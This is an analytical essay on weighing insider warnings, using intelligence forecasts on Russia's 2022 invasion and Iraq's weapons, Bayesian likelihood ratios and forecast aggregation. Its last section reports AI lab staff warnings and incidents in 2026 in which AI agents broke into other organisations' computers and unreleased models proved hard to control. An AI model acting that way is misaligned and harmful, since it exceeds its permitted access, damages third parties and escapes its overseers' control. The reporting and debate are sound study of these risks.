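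The National Interest's *Why Did the Experts Fail to Predict Russia's Invasion of Ukraine?* (2024) reports a different complaint, that Cohen and O'Brien wanted to discredit opponents of full support for Ukraine. That may be true, but it does not change the content of the 181 pieces. The same article cites the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow's finding that countries which started wars since 1945 lost 80% of them. This base rate would have helped forecasters predict the war's final result, but not necessarily its first weeks. In 2003 the United States took Baghdad in three weeks and then fought an insurgency for years, and the CIA expected roughly the same to happen to Russia.

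The study is limited as an account of insiders because it covers only unclassified work. Its claim that the intelligence agencies made similar errors is an inference from congressional testimony and press reports. It attributes the errors to a small circle of think-tank specialists, an explanation that may not apply to intelligence officers.

### Iraq's missing weapons

In October 2002 the American agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint report, on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. It stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and, if left unchecked, would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade. The agencies ranked their confidence in these claims:

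- **High:** Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons and was continuing its weapons programmes, parts of which the agencies were not detecting.
- **Moderate:** Iraq did not yet have a nuclear weapon but was likely to have one by 2007 to 2009.
- **Low:** the agencies could say when Saddam Hussein would use such weapons, or whether he would share them with al-Qaeda.

The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that then searched the country, found some old munitions but no stockpiles. It concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stocks in 1991 and had not restarted its nuclear weapons programme.

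The US Senate Intelligence Committee reported in 2004 that the evidence did not support most of the main judgements in the 2002 US intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons. After UN inspectors left in 1998, the agencies had no human source of their own inside Iraq reporting on the weapons. Analysts presumed that the weapons programmes existed, so they treated ambiguous purchases as proof and missing evidence as a sign of concealment. They also based new assessments on old ones without carrying over the uncertainty in the old ones.

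The presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded in 2005 that US intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgements about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. Their claim that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories rested largely on one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, whom Germany's intelligence service, the BND, would not let American officers question. Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the defector's story to the UN Security Council in February 2003 and said of the speech's claims, "These are not assertions." The defector later admitted that he had invented the story. The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the agencies' conclusions, but it was not authorized to examine how policymakers had used those conclusions.

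British inquiries found similar faults. Lord Butler's review concluded in 2004 that the government's public dossier had made the intelligence seem firmer than it was, and that worst-case estimates had lost their caveats as they circulated. Sir John Chilcot's inquiry reported in 2016 that ministers had presented the threat with unjustified certainty. It also found that neither the intelligence committee nor the policymakers had ever examined whether Iraq might no longer have such weapons.

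Some insiders dissented on Iraq. The State Department's intelligence bureau, INR, saw no compelling case that Iraq was pursuing a comprehensive nuclear weapons programme. Energy Department experts thought that the aluminium tubes Iraq was buying were probably not for enriching uranium, and Air Force intelligence doubted that Iraq had designed its drones mainly to spread germs or chemicals. But even INR, the most accurate of the dissenters, wrongly accepted that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

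Outsiders could check some of the American claims about Iraq before the war. UN inspectors had returned in November 2002, and on 7 March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. Outsiders therefore had a second source, with its own access to Iraq, that contradicted the American account. In early 2022, by contrast, commercial satellite photographs supported the officials' warnings about Ukraine.

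American agencies had excellent evidence of a Russian invasion plan, but went wrong on a question that this evidence did not answer. On Iraq, they had little direct evidence for their central claim, that the country had weapons programmes. The two warnings sounded alike from the outside, which is partly why some allies brought up Iraq when they doubted the warnings in 2022. The wording did give some indication of the difference. In December 2021 American officials volunteered that they had no evidence of a decision to invade, whereas the 2002 estimate expressed high confidence in the weapons programmes.

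### Alarms that came to nothing

In spring 2021, Secretary of State Blinken said Russia had more forces on Ukraine's borders than at any time since 2014, and Ukrainian sources counted as many as 80,000 troops. No invasion followed that spring, but Blinken had not forecast one, so his statement was not a false alarm. There were better grounds for alarm that autumn. In September Russia held a large exercise, Zapad-21, which involved Belarus, and British officials became concerned when important units remained there afterwards with stockpiles of ammunition.

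Other alarms are also hard to classify. The United States warned of a chemical attack, and officials feared a wave of cyberattacks on Ukraine and its allies. Merchant and Lee found in June 2022 that neither had happened. One official suggested that Russia might have decided against a chemical attack because of the international reaction it would cause, in which case the warning may have helped prevent one.

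An agency that never raises a false alarm is probably warning too rarely. Gustafson and colleagues describe the trade-off between warning on slight evidence, which leads people to stop listening, and waiting for strong evidence, which may make the warning too late to use.

Agencies also tend to overcorrect after a famous mistake. In 2021 they expected the Afghan army to hold out for up to a year, according to the South China Morning Post, and Kabul fell within days. Gustafson and colleagues suggest that this made analysts reluctant to be optimistic about Ukraine six months later. Butler saw the same thing in British work on Iraq, where analysts who had underestimated Saddam's weapons programmes before the 1991 Gulf War became too ready to assume the worst.

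### Hindsight and the choice of cases

People who know how an event turned out overestimate how predictable it was. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had volunteers read about a little-known nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them how it had ended and asked them to estimate how likely that ending would have seemed beforehand. They gave it a higher probability than people who had not been told the ending, and they judged different facts to be relevant.

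The Russian weaknesses widely cited by the summer of 2022 should be treated with caution. Renz points out that poor morale and leadership had not stopped Russia from achieving its aims in Crimea and Syria, so before the invasion these weaknesses were compatible with victory. Assessments of the forecasts also depend on when they are made. In October 2024 Russia held about 18% of Ukraine, and the National Interest article argued that historians would call the war a Russian victory if it ended then. A forecast that Russia would gain territory looks better from that date, but the forecast that Kyiv would fall in days does not.

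Choosing well-known cases distorts the lesson further. Every warning record has four kinds of entry:

| | The event happened | The event did not happen |
|---|---|---|
| **Agencies warned** | Invasion of Ukraine, 2022 | Rapid fall of Kyiv, 2022 |
| **Agencies gave no clear warning** | Attack on Israel, 1973; seizure of Crimea, 2014 | Thousands of quiet weeks on quiet borders |

Suppose agencies issue 100 warnings and 30 come true. If historians write about 27 of those 30 but only 10 of the 70 false alarms, their readers will conclude that 73% of warnings come true, while readers of books about intelligence failures will conclude that hardly any do.

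INR's reputation raises the same problem, because people remember the dissents that proved right. *The Bureau of Intelligence and Research and Washington Politics* (Beck, 2005) credits it with correct dissents on Vietnam and Iraq, and its work on Ukraine adds a third. ClearanceJobs describes INR's reliance on opinion polling, which might plausibly help it judge a population's will to resist better than other agencies do. But without a list of INR's mistaken dissents, nobody can say how much more it deserves to be believed.

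A fair sample would include every warning that an agency issued over a fixed period, with its wording, deadline and probability recorded before the outcome was known. It would also include the harms that the agency missed and the periods in which it rightly issued no warning. Warnings that may have prevented the harm would need a separate category, so that successful warnings aren't counted as errors.

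### What scored forecasts show

Researchers have come close to this standard for ordinary intelligence forecasts. In *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts against what happened. The forecasts came from the reports of a Canadian government unit that covered the Middle East and Africa, and its analysts had attached probabilities to them.

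The analysts were well calibrated. They were also good at discrimination, which is the ability to give high probabilities to events that happen and low ones to events that do not. Someone who forecast a 30% chance of rain every day in a place where it rained on 30% of days would be perfectly calibrated but have no discrimination. Senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones.

The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. An underconfident forecaster might, for example, give an 80% probability to events that happen 95% of the time. The Canadian analysts were more underconfident on harder questions and on those that mattered more to policy. Adjusting their probabilities to correct for this improved the forecasts.

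Someone who knew only about Iraq and Kyiv would have expected the opposite. The sample is better evidence than two famous failures, but it comes from one unit in one country and covers forecasts of every kind, not only warnings of disaster. Agencies can be accurate on routine questions that they answer every week and get regular feedback on, and still do badly on a war or a hidden weapons programme that they assess once in a decade.

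## How far a warning should move a forecast

The Canadian analysts' record is a reason to take intelligence forecasts seriously in general, but it doesn't show how many points a particular warning should add to a forecast. That depends on how likely insiders would be to issue the warning if the danger were real, and how likely if there were no danger. Most arguments about whether to believe insiders are about how likely a warning is when there is no danger.

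### Odds and likelihood ratios

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, gives the new forecast in one multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a reader in December 2021 puts the chance that Russia is planning to invade at 35%, the Metaculus community's 12 December figure for an invasion. The odds are 0.35 ÷ 0.65, or 0.54. American officials then issue a new warning. The reader thinks they would do so 80% of the time if the plan were real and 20% if it were not, so the likelihood ratio is 4. The new odds are 0.54 × 4, or 2.15, which is a probability of 68%.

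A reader who starts at 5% and trusts the officials just as much ends at 17%. Moving that reader to 68% would take a likelihood ratio of about 41. The Estonian and French ambassadors, who heard the same briefing in Brussels, could therefore have found it equally credible and still reached opposite conclusions. The argument that Russia would lose too much by invading is a reason for a low starting forecast, not a reason to doubt American officials' honesty.

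A leader may also plan an invasion and not carry it out. If a leader with a real plan carries it out 70% of the time and never invades without one, a reader who is 68% sure the plan is real should put the chance of an invasion at about 48%. Even a reader who is certain of the plan should go no higher than 70%.

The formula can also be used to infer how much weight forecasters gave to new evidence from the change in their odds. The odds on Metaculus doubled between 12 December and 18 January, so its users treated everything they learned in those five weeks, official warnings and diplomatic news combined, as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2.

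### Three agencies and one intercept

A further warning multiplies the odds again only if it comes from separate evidence. Three independent sources, each with a ratio of 4, have a combined ratio of 4 × 4 × 4, or 64, and raise a 35% forecast to 97%. If three agencies each repeat one intercepted phone call, the ratio is still 4 and the forecast stays at 68%.

Real cases usually fall in between, because agencies that share an intercept may still interpret it separately. Suppose the 20% chance of a false warning combines a 15% chance that the intercept itself is misleading, perhaps because the speakers were boasting, with a 5% chance that an agency misreads a harmless one. Adding agencies can remove only the risk of misreading, so the ratio can rise from 4 to at most 80 ÷ 15, or 5.3, and the forecast to at most 74%.

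How much weight agreement between agencies deserves depends on where each one got its evidence. British intelligence had collected some of its own evidence on Russian intentions in 2021, so Britain's agreement with Washington added some independent support. By contrast, the claim about Iraq's mobile laboratories rested largely on one defector, no matter how many officials repeated it.

Doubts, like warnings, can come from a single source. Before the invasion, sceptical governments could point to one another's doubts, so five such governments amounted to fewer than five independent judgements.

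### Doubts about motives

People often dismiss a warning because the person giving it has something to gain. In terms of the formula, they are claiming that the person would be quite likely to give the warning even if there were no danger. The table again starts from 35%, keeps the chance of a warning at 80% if the plan is real, and varies the chance of a warning if it is not.

| Chance of a warning if there is no plan | Likelihood ratio | New forecast |
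|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16 | 90% |
| 20% | 4 | 68% |
| 40% | 2 | 52% |
| 80% | 1 | 35% |

Anyone whose forecast doesn't move at all is assuming, as in the last row, that officials would be just as likely to warn without a plan as with one. Few of the commentators who distrusted Washington in 2022 made so strong a claim. Iraq was a good reason to raise the estimated chance of a warning without a plan, but a reader who doubled it from 20% to 40% should still have raised their forecast from 35% to 52%. The same reasoning applies to the suspicion that AI companies exaggerate the dangers of their products for publicity.

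A motive for warning is a reason to discount the warning only if it would also lead someone to warn when there is no danger. American officials were open about why they published intelligence about Russia. TIME reports Burns's view that the releases had denied Putin "false narratives" to spread, and that the government went on to publish intelligence about China, Iran and Hamas. That motive does not make the 2022 warnings much less credible, because exposing a pretext in advance is useful mainly if somebody is preparing one. A government that wanted support for its own war would have had more reason to raise a false alarm.

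A warner's concessions are also informative. In December 2021, American officials admitted that there was no evidence Russia had decided to invade, which they probably would not have done if they had been trying to frighten the public.

Selective release is harder to allow for, because every published document may be genuine. Dudding's *Spinning Secrets* describes recent American presidents declassifying documents that fit their chosen story and keeping conflicting ones secret. Suppose officials hold ten independent reports on a country, and each has a 50% chance of looking alarming if the country is planning an attack and a 10% chance if it is not. An alarming report picked at random has a likelihood ratio of 5. But if officials search all ten for an alarming report, they will find at least one 65% of the time when there is no plan (1 − 0.9¹⁰) and almost always when there is, so the one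 they publish has a ratio of only about 1.5. A reader who started at 35% would move to 73% after the random report, but only to 45% after the selected one.

### When a warning costs something

A warning is more convincing if the person giving it has a lot to lose by being wrong, because fewer people will then raise a false alarm. An official might gain attention worth 20 from a dramatic warning but lose a reputation worth 100 if it proved wrong. If the official thinks the danger is 90% likely, the expected result of speaking is 20 − 0.1 × 100, a gain of 10, so they give the warning. If they think it is 5% likely, the expected result is 20 − 0.95 × 100, a loss of 75, so they keep quiet.

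A warning is evidence of its source's sincerity only if it can be proved wrong. American officials risked ridicule by naming dates and troop numbers in early 2022, and some people did mock them when the dates passed. Saying that an attack "could" come at some point would have carried almost no such risk. The warnings may also have cost Ukraine's economy more than $15 billion, but Washington did not bear that loss, so it was no evidence of Washington's sincerity. Moving the American embassy out of Kyiv was better evidence because the United States bore the burden itself.

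Giving up a job or money to speak is a slightly different signal, since the warner loses it whether the warning is right or wrong. It rules out people who care little about the danger or only want a promotion. Someone who expects fame or a better job afterwards has given up less than it seems.

When officials make a personal sacrifice to give a warning, it is evidence that they believe the warning, not that they have read the evidence correctly. Suppose that officials give 80 warnings in 100 cases with real danger and 20 in 100 cases without any, and that 12 of those 20 false warnings come from people who are exaggerating and 8 from people who have honestly misread the evidence. If warning required a sacrifice large enough to deter every exaggerator, the likelihood ratio would rise from 4 to 10 (80 ÷ 8), and a reader who started at 35% would move to 84% instead of 68%. The 8 honest mistakes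 would remain however large the sacrifice. Most of the American analysts who were wrong about Iraq, for example, seem to have believed what they wrote.

Fear of what they could lose would also keep some honest people quiet. If a quarter of them said nothing, officials would give 60 warnings per 100 real dangers and 6 per 100 harmless cases. The ratio would still be 10, so each warning would be as convincing as before, but there would be fewer warnings.

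### Constant warnings and silence

A warning from someone who is always warning gives a reader little reason to change a forecast. If an analyst warns of war in 95% of the months before a war and in 90% of other months, the likelihood ratio is 1.06, and a reader who puts the chance of war at 35% should move to 36% after a warning. The analyst's silence would be much more informative. It occurs in 5% of the months before a war and 10% of other months, a ratio of 0.5, so a month without a warning should move the same reader from 35% to 21%.

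In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues suggest that specialists might drift towards constant alarm because people who study nuclear proliferation for a living benefit professionally when the spread of nuclear weapons seems likely. They add that prudent specialists know that raising false alarms too often damages the credibility of the whole field.

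A warning without a deadline also has an unfair advantage, since small yearly risks add up. If the chance of an event is f in each year and the years are independent, its chance over T years is

1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

Tetlock and colleagues calculate that an event with a 1% chance of happening each year has a 63% chance of happening within a century. Someone who predicts a war without saying when may well be right eventually without having known anything about the year it would come.

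Silence is evidence against a danger when insiders would have known about it and would have spoken. With the original figures, officials stay silent 20% of the time if the plan is real and 80% of the time if it is not, a ratio of 0.25, so a reader should lower a 35% forecast to 12%. The average of the two possible forecasts, weighted by how likely each is, must equal the starting forecast. The reader expects a warning 41% of the time (0.35 × 0.8 + 0.65 × 0.2), which would raise the forecast to 68%, and silence 59% of the time. The average is 0.41 × 68% + 0.59 × 12%, or 35%. A reader who would raise a forecast after a warning therefore has to lower it when no warning comes.

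But many insiders would stay silent even if they knew of a danger. If secrecy rules mean that an official warns in public only 10% of the time when the danger is real and 2% when it is not, silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.92 and lowers the forecast by only two points. Before the invasion, silence from a European service without good sources in the Kremlin was also weak evidence, because that service would probably have had nothing to report whether or not Russia planned to invade.

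### Combining many forecasts

A platform that combines a crowd's forecasts into one figure has to decide how much weight to give the people who disagree. Suppose nine people estimate the chance of an invasion. Seven rely on public evidence and say 35%. The other two have seen the invasion plan. The table shows how four methods combine the nine forecasts, depending on how sure those two are.

| Method | Two insiders at 95% | Two insiders at 99.9% |
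|---|---|---|
| Median | 35% | 35% |
| Arithmetic mean | 48% | 49% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 54% | 74% |
| The same, extremized by 1.55 | 65% | 88% |

The median is the middle forecast when all nine are in order. It would be 35% whatever the two insiders said, because their forecasts would be at the end of the order. Four insiders in a group of nine could not change it either, but a fifth would move it to their figure.

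The arithmetic mean adds the nine probabilities and divides by nine. The insiders' forecasts do move it, but a confident insider moves it almost as much as a nearly certain one, because 95% and 99.9% are close together as probabilities, even though they are far apart as odds (19 to 1 and 999 to 1).

The geometric mean of odds uses that difference. It multiplies the nine odds together and takes the ninth root, which is the natural way to average them if evidence multiplies odds. But it also gives anyone with an extreme opinion a lot of influence. If the two insiders are replaced with two pundits who are certain there will be no war and each say 0.1%, the geometric mean falls to 12%, while the arithmetic mean is 27%.

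*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the arithmetic mean, using the case of two experts who give 10% and 1%. A reader who thinks one of them is right, but cannot tell which, should say 5.5%, the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean of the odds gives only 3.2%. The argument is sound for rival guesses like these, but it does not cover forecasters who each hold different evidence and could all have learned from one another.

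Extremizing is meant for that situation. It moves a pooled probability further from the starting point because forecasters hold different pieces of evidence:

final odds = starting odds × (pooled odds ÷ starting odds)ᵈ

The example of the three agencies shows what d does. Each began at 35%, learned something with a likelihood ratio of 4, and now says 68%, so any method of averaging their forecasts gives 68%. If they all learned the same thing, that is correct, and d should be 1. If each learned something separate, the right answer is 97%, which the formula gives when d is 3. So d is roughly the number of independent pieces of evidence in the group.

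Nobody knows that number, so forecasters estimate d from past questions. Astral Codex Ten, which used extremizing to combine the entries in its 2022 contest, reports that a d of 1.55 had worked best on Metaculus data. With that d, the three agencies' pooled forecast is 82%. The blog also cautions that the more closely forecasters agree, the less one should extremize, because they have probably read the same things.

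Tetlock and colleagues give a rule for choosing how to combine forecasts. If forecasters have similar information and differ because of random mistakes, simple averaging cancels the mistakes. If they differ because they know different things, a more elaborate method should do better, provided it starts from a good estimate of what everybody believed beforehand. The amateurs forecasting the invasion mostly read the same news, so there would have been little reason to extremize their average heavily, meaning to push it much closer to 0% or 100%.

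### Whether secrecy makes people more trusting

Experiments suggest that people give information extra credit simply for being secret. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) reports three experiments on American foreign policy. In one, participants gave secret information more weight than public information when recommending which foreign political candidates to favour.

For the other two, they used real government papers, which they described in *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?* in The New York Times. They gave participants two 1995 policy papers, one from the State Department and one from the National Security Council, that took opposite sides on whether the United States should try to stop a sale of fighter jets between foreign countries. They told each participant that one of the two, chosen at random, had once been classified. Most participants thought that paper was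 more accurate and better reasoned.

The last experiment used a 1978 memo by National Security Council staff about selling fighter jets to Taiwan. Some participants were told that the memo had been secret, and others that it had always been public. Those told it had been secret found it more useful and accurate, and judged the council's decision wiser.

Since the text was the same, the label should have made no difference to anyone who could judge the text. Outside the laboratory, a secret label might be a fair clue to quality if agencies tend to classify their best material, but they also classify much mediocre material and may overrate it. The National Intelligence University (2023) says that American agencies strongly prefer classified to open sources, and that this sometimes reduces accuracy. A secret source may deserve a high likelihood ratio because of what it could see, and a reader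 should be able to say what that was.

Hints can have a similar effect even without a document. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) argues from two national survey experiments that anonymous officials' remarks can increase support for military action by encouraging people to think it is succeeding.

These results seem at odds with the disbelief of early 2022, probably because the participants in the experiments read whole documents about disputes in which they had no stake. In 2022 the public heard a spokesman's summary of evidence that nobody would show them, and the governments that doubted the warning already had strong views about Putin. The secrecy heuristic may have helped American officials persuade some people, but it was clearly weaker than a firm belief that an invasion made no sense.

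### Crowds against intelligence analysts

Many people believe that amateurs forecast 30% better than analysts with access to secrets. If that is true, secrets are less valuable than people assume, and the result would justify discounting insiders generally.

The comparison was possible because American agencies had their own prediction market. From 2010, analysts traded points on the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, which ran on a classified network. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that the market drew about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people. Meanwhile, the agencies' research arm ran the public tournament that Tetlock's Good Judgment Project won.

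On 1 November 2013 the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius wrote that the tournament's top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average for analysts who could read intercepts. *Superforecasters* (Karvetski 2021), a paper published by the company Good Judgment, attributed the margin of over 30% to the superforecasters, the top 2% of participants.

The study usually cited for the figure compared the analysts' market with the project's most accurate method of combining its forecasts, not with superforecasters alone. Seth Goldstein, who managed the tournament for the government, and his colleagues used 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. The project's method was 34.7% more accurate. It drew on thousands of ordinary volunteers as well as a few dozen superforecasters, gave more weight to people with good records and relevant expertise, and then moved the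 combined forecast closer to 0% or 100%.

*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) argues that much of the gap came from that processing. When the project's volunteers traded in a prediction market, as the analysts did, they did about as well as the analysts. A plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse. According to a remark quoted in AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the project led the analysts' market by 25 or 30%, about as much as the superforecasters led the project's own market. The two markets must then have been roughly level, which supports the review's argument.

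In *Comparing superforecasting and the intelligence community*, Good Judgment executives Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler replied that they had no data comparing any superforecaster with any analyst, and admitted that their own website had added to the confusion. They pointed out that fewer than a fifth of Goldstein's questions had closed when Ignatius published his column, so the figure in the column may have come from the previous year's results. Their case for the superforecasters is indirect. A year after Goldstein's study, superforecasters trading in their own market did about as well as the method that had beaten the analysts by 34.7%. This is suggestive, but the two comparisons used different years and questions, and finding no difference between two methods does not prove them equal.

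Other explanations are still possible, and nobody has separated their effects. Goldstein's team compared many methods and chose the best one afterwards, although several others came within 2% of it. The volunteers received gift cards for taking part. Christian Ruhl, commenting on the review, noted that an analyst who specialised in the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the rouble for fun, so the market may not have measured expertise at all. He also thought the analysts might have relied too heavily on secret information because it was secret.

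*Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compared the analysts' market with the analysts' own written reports, using 99 forecasts extracted from 41 reports. The reports expressed probabilities in words, so five experienced analysts who had not written them estimated the numbers implied. The market was significantly more accurate.

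Mandel (2019) reanalysed the data in *Too soon to tell* and found that the five readers' own forecasts, made before they read each report, were about as accurate as the market's, with average Brier scores of 0.194 and 0.188. Their estimates of what the reports implied were less accurate, scoring 0.252. Translating the reports' prose into numbers seems to have added error, so the original study could not show that the reports themselves were less accurate than the market.

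After reading the reports, the same five people revised their own forecasts, and their score improved to 0.150. Part of that gain may be due to news that had come out since the report, which they were also allowed to use, rather than to inside information.

Technicalities and colleagues found just one study that compared a crowd of skilled forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters outperformed the experts by only about 3%.

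An average over many questions is also a poor guide to the few where secret information is decisive, and whether Putin would attack was plausibly one of those few. Suppose insiders and outsiders both score 0.15 on 95 questions. On the other five, where the insiders have seen a plan, they score 0.02 and the outsiders 0.40. Overall the insiders score 0.144 and the outsiders 0.163, a difference of about 12%, which a better method of combining the outsiders' forecasts could easily hide.

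The analysts' market ran out of funding in 2020, so it could not have settled the matter in 2022. One official estimated that only 10 to 20 finished reports ever cited it. Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals about the reasons, and 56% mentioned decision-makers' lack of interest in numerical probabilities. By the winter of 2021, readers of American warnings had to estimate the probabilities themselves.

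### Whether to defer to an informed minority

In the group of nine, the seven outsiders' forecasts give no reason to doubt the two insiders, because the outsiders have not seen the plan and would presumably also say 95% if they had. Adding a thousand more outsiders at 35% would not change that. This argument for deferring to insiders applies to the American and British officials who had seen evidence of Putin's plans. Tetlock and colleagues found some support for it in a different setting. In forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead, specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons.

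Specialists did no better than generalists at forecasting changes to national borders, a subject closer to the question forecasters faced in Ukraine. The samples were small and the study did not test the value of secret evidence, so neither result is strong. But they suggest that expertise helps more on some subjects than others, and an outsider may not know beforehand which kind a warning concerns.

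The larger difficulty is identifying the informed minority. Many groups that expect a disaster believe they have seen something everyone else has missed, and people remember the ones who were right. People who choose to spend a career watching Russia may also have been more worried about it than most before they read anything secret. Anyone who always deferred to insiders would have believed that Iraq had stockpiles of banned weapons. Intelligence agencies could make it easier to decide whom to believe by publishing how accurate their past estimates were. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, point out that American agencies do not systematically score their estimates, which leaves both their critics and their defenders arguing from a handful of cases.

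Deferring is a matter of degree, though. A reader who thinks there is a chance t that the two insiders have really seen a plan, and would otherwise agree with the seven outsiders, should forecast

95% × t + 35% × (1 − t)

Suppose a forecaster starts at 35% and would move to 95% if sure that the insiders were neither bluffing nor mistaken. If the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance of that, the forecast should rise to 65%. Even a suspicious forecaster who puts the chance at 10% should move to 41%. Staying at 35% would require certainty that the insiders are bluffing or mistaken, and very few outsiders are in a position to be certain of that.

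The reader can also improve the estimate of t by checking insiders' claims about things outsiders can see. Suppose people with real access get such details right 95% of the time and bluffers 50% of the time. If three independent details check out, the odds of real access rise by a factor of 6.9, so a reader who began with t at 50% should raise both t and the forecast to 87%. In early 2022, satellite photographs confirmed the American figures for Russian troops. This was strong evidence that the officials were reporting honestly, but much weaker evidence that they knew what Putin intended. Britain's claim that Moscow was seeking a new leader for Kyiv would have tested that better, but nobody outside government could check it.

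## What AI lab insiders warn of and what they can see

People who work at AI companies see models and test results that the public cannot, and since 2024 many of them have warned that AI could become dangerous. In the summer of 2026, several companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Outsiders can now compare some of that private evidence with insiders' earlier warnings.

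### Warnings from 2024 to 2026

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They named risks as grave as human extinction, but their main complaint was that AI companies knew a great deal about their systems' dangers and had almost no duty to share it. They asked the companies to drop contracts that forbade staff to criticise them over risks, to create an anonymous channel for raising concerns with boards and regulators, and not to punish staff who went public when other routes had failed. One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign such a contract when he left OpenAI that spring, although he expected to lose his shares as a result.

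In January 2025 Steven Adler, a safety researcher who had left OpenAI, wrote that he was "pretty terrified" by the pace of AI development. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who had led research on safeguards at Anthropic, another leading AI company, resigned with a public letter saying that the world was in peril from AI and several other crises. Neither man described a test result or an incident, so their statements are better evidence of how worried they were than of what they had seen.

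Company leaders then began to say similar things. In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in which, according to Semafor, he predicted that AI would soon be "better than humans at essentially everything" and called disaster plausible but not inevitable. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reports that in June OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international body that could slow development if necessary, a week after Anthropic made a similar statement. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Fortune (2026). It asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case the world ever needed one, so even someone who thought a slowdown would probably be unnecessary could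 have signed it.

The September warnings were more definite. On 6 September, Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that no company had solved the problem of controlling and monitoring its models well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He wanted mandatory safety standards for every company to meet before developing stronger models, enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies. OpenAI had released its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, three days earlier (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*). But the company had also slowed its most advanced work after an incident in July, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

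Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September, and the leaders of other large AI companies backed him, according to Gibson's *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (2026). Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gives two reasons. AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. And in July a large group of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had attacked another company. He proposed that each company first let outside evaluators work inside it almost as employees do. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states.

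Amodei had thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about controlling stronger ones. He had warned about AI's risks for years but hadn't always wanted to slow down, so outsiders can learn more from his change of mind than from another appeal by a lifelong advocate of pausing.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making models act as people intend), wrote in September that AI had a nonzero chance of destroying humanity within a decade, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks*. President Trump called demands for a slowdown a "hoax" that would weaken the United States against China.

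### The Axios report and the replies to it

On 24 November the news site Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), based on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. Mills reported that both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The sources said these models had been difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed anyone could release them safely. Staff were arguing about whether to keep future models for internal use and whether to train new ones at all. Some feared that executives would put profits before safety.

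Two dozen sources cannot show how common these views are at companies with thousands of employees. Some of the sources worked elsewhere, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. The sources were anonymous, so being wrong would do little harm to their reputations, though they may have risked their jobs by speaking.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal did not make it safe, that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt it, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. In the replies Mills quotes, neither spokesperson disputed that the models are hard to control. Altman had publicly endorsed Pachocki's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development and called it the most important thing OpenAI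 had published in a while.

Insiders disagree about whether anyone can fix the problem. Some told Axios that they thought it could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. In late November, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that pausing AI was neither feasible nor desirable, and that developers could make the risks "very small" with the right choices. He proposed a law that would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators inside companies. It would also limit how far AI could speed up its own development and set a pace for the most advanced work.

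People outside the companies criticised this plan as too weak. Lifland (2026) argued in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China, and wanted to pause AI research as soon as possible. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo now runs. Mowshowitz (2026) objected in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's strategy of leading the industry by example also encourages other companies to race. An employee who comes to agree with these critics has a reason to resign, so the opinions of current staff probably understate how many people with inside experience favour a pause. Surveys of public statements also miss people who think the danger is slight, because they have little reason to write essays about it.

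### Observations, inferences and forecasts

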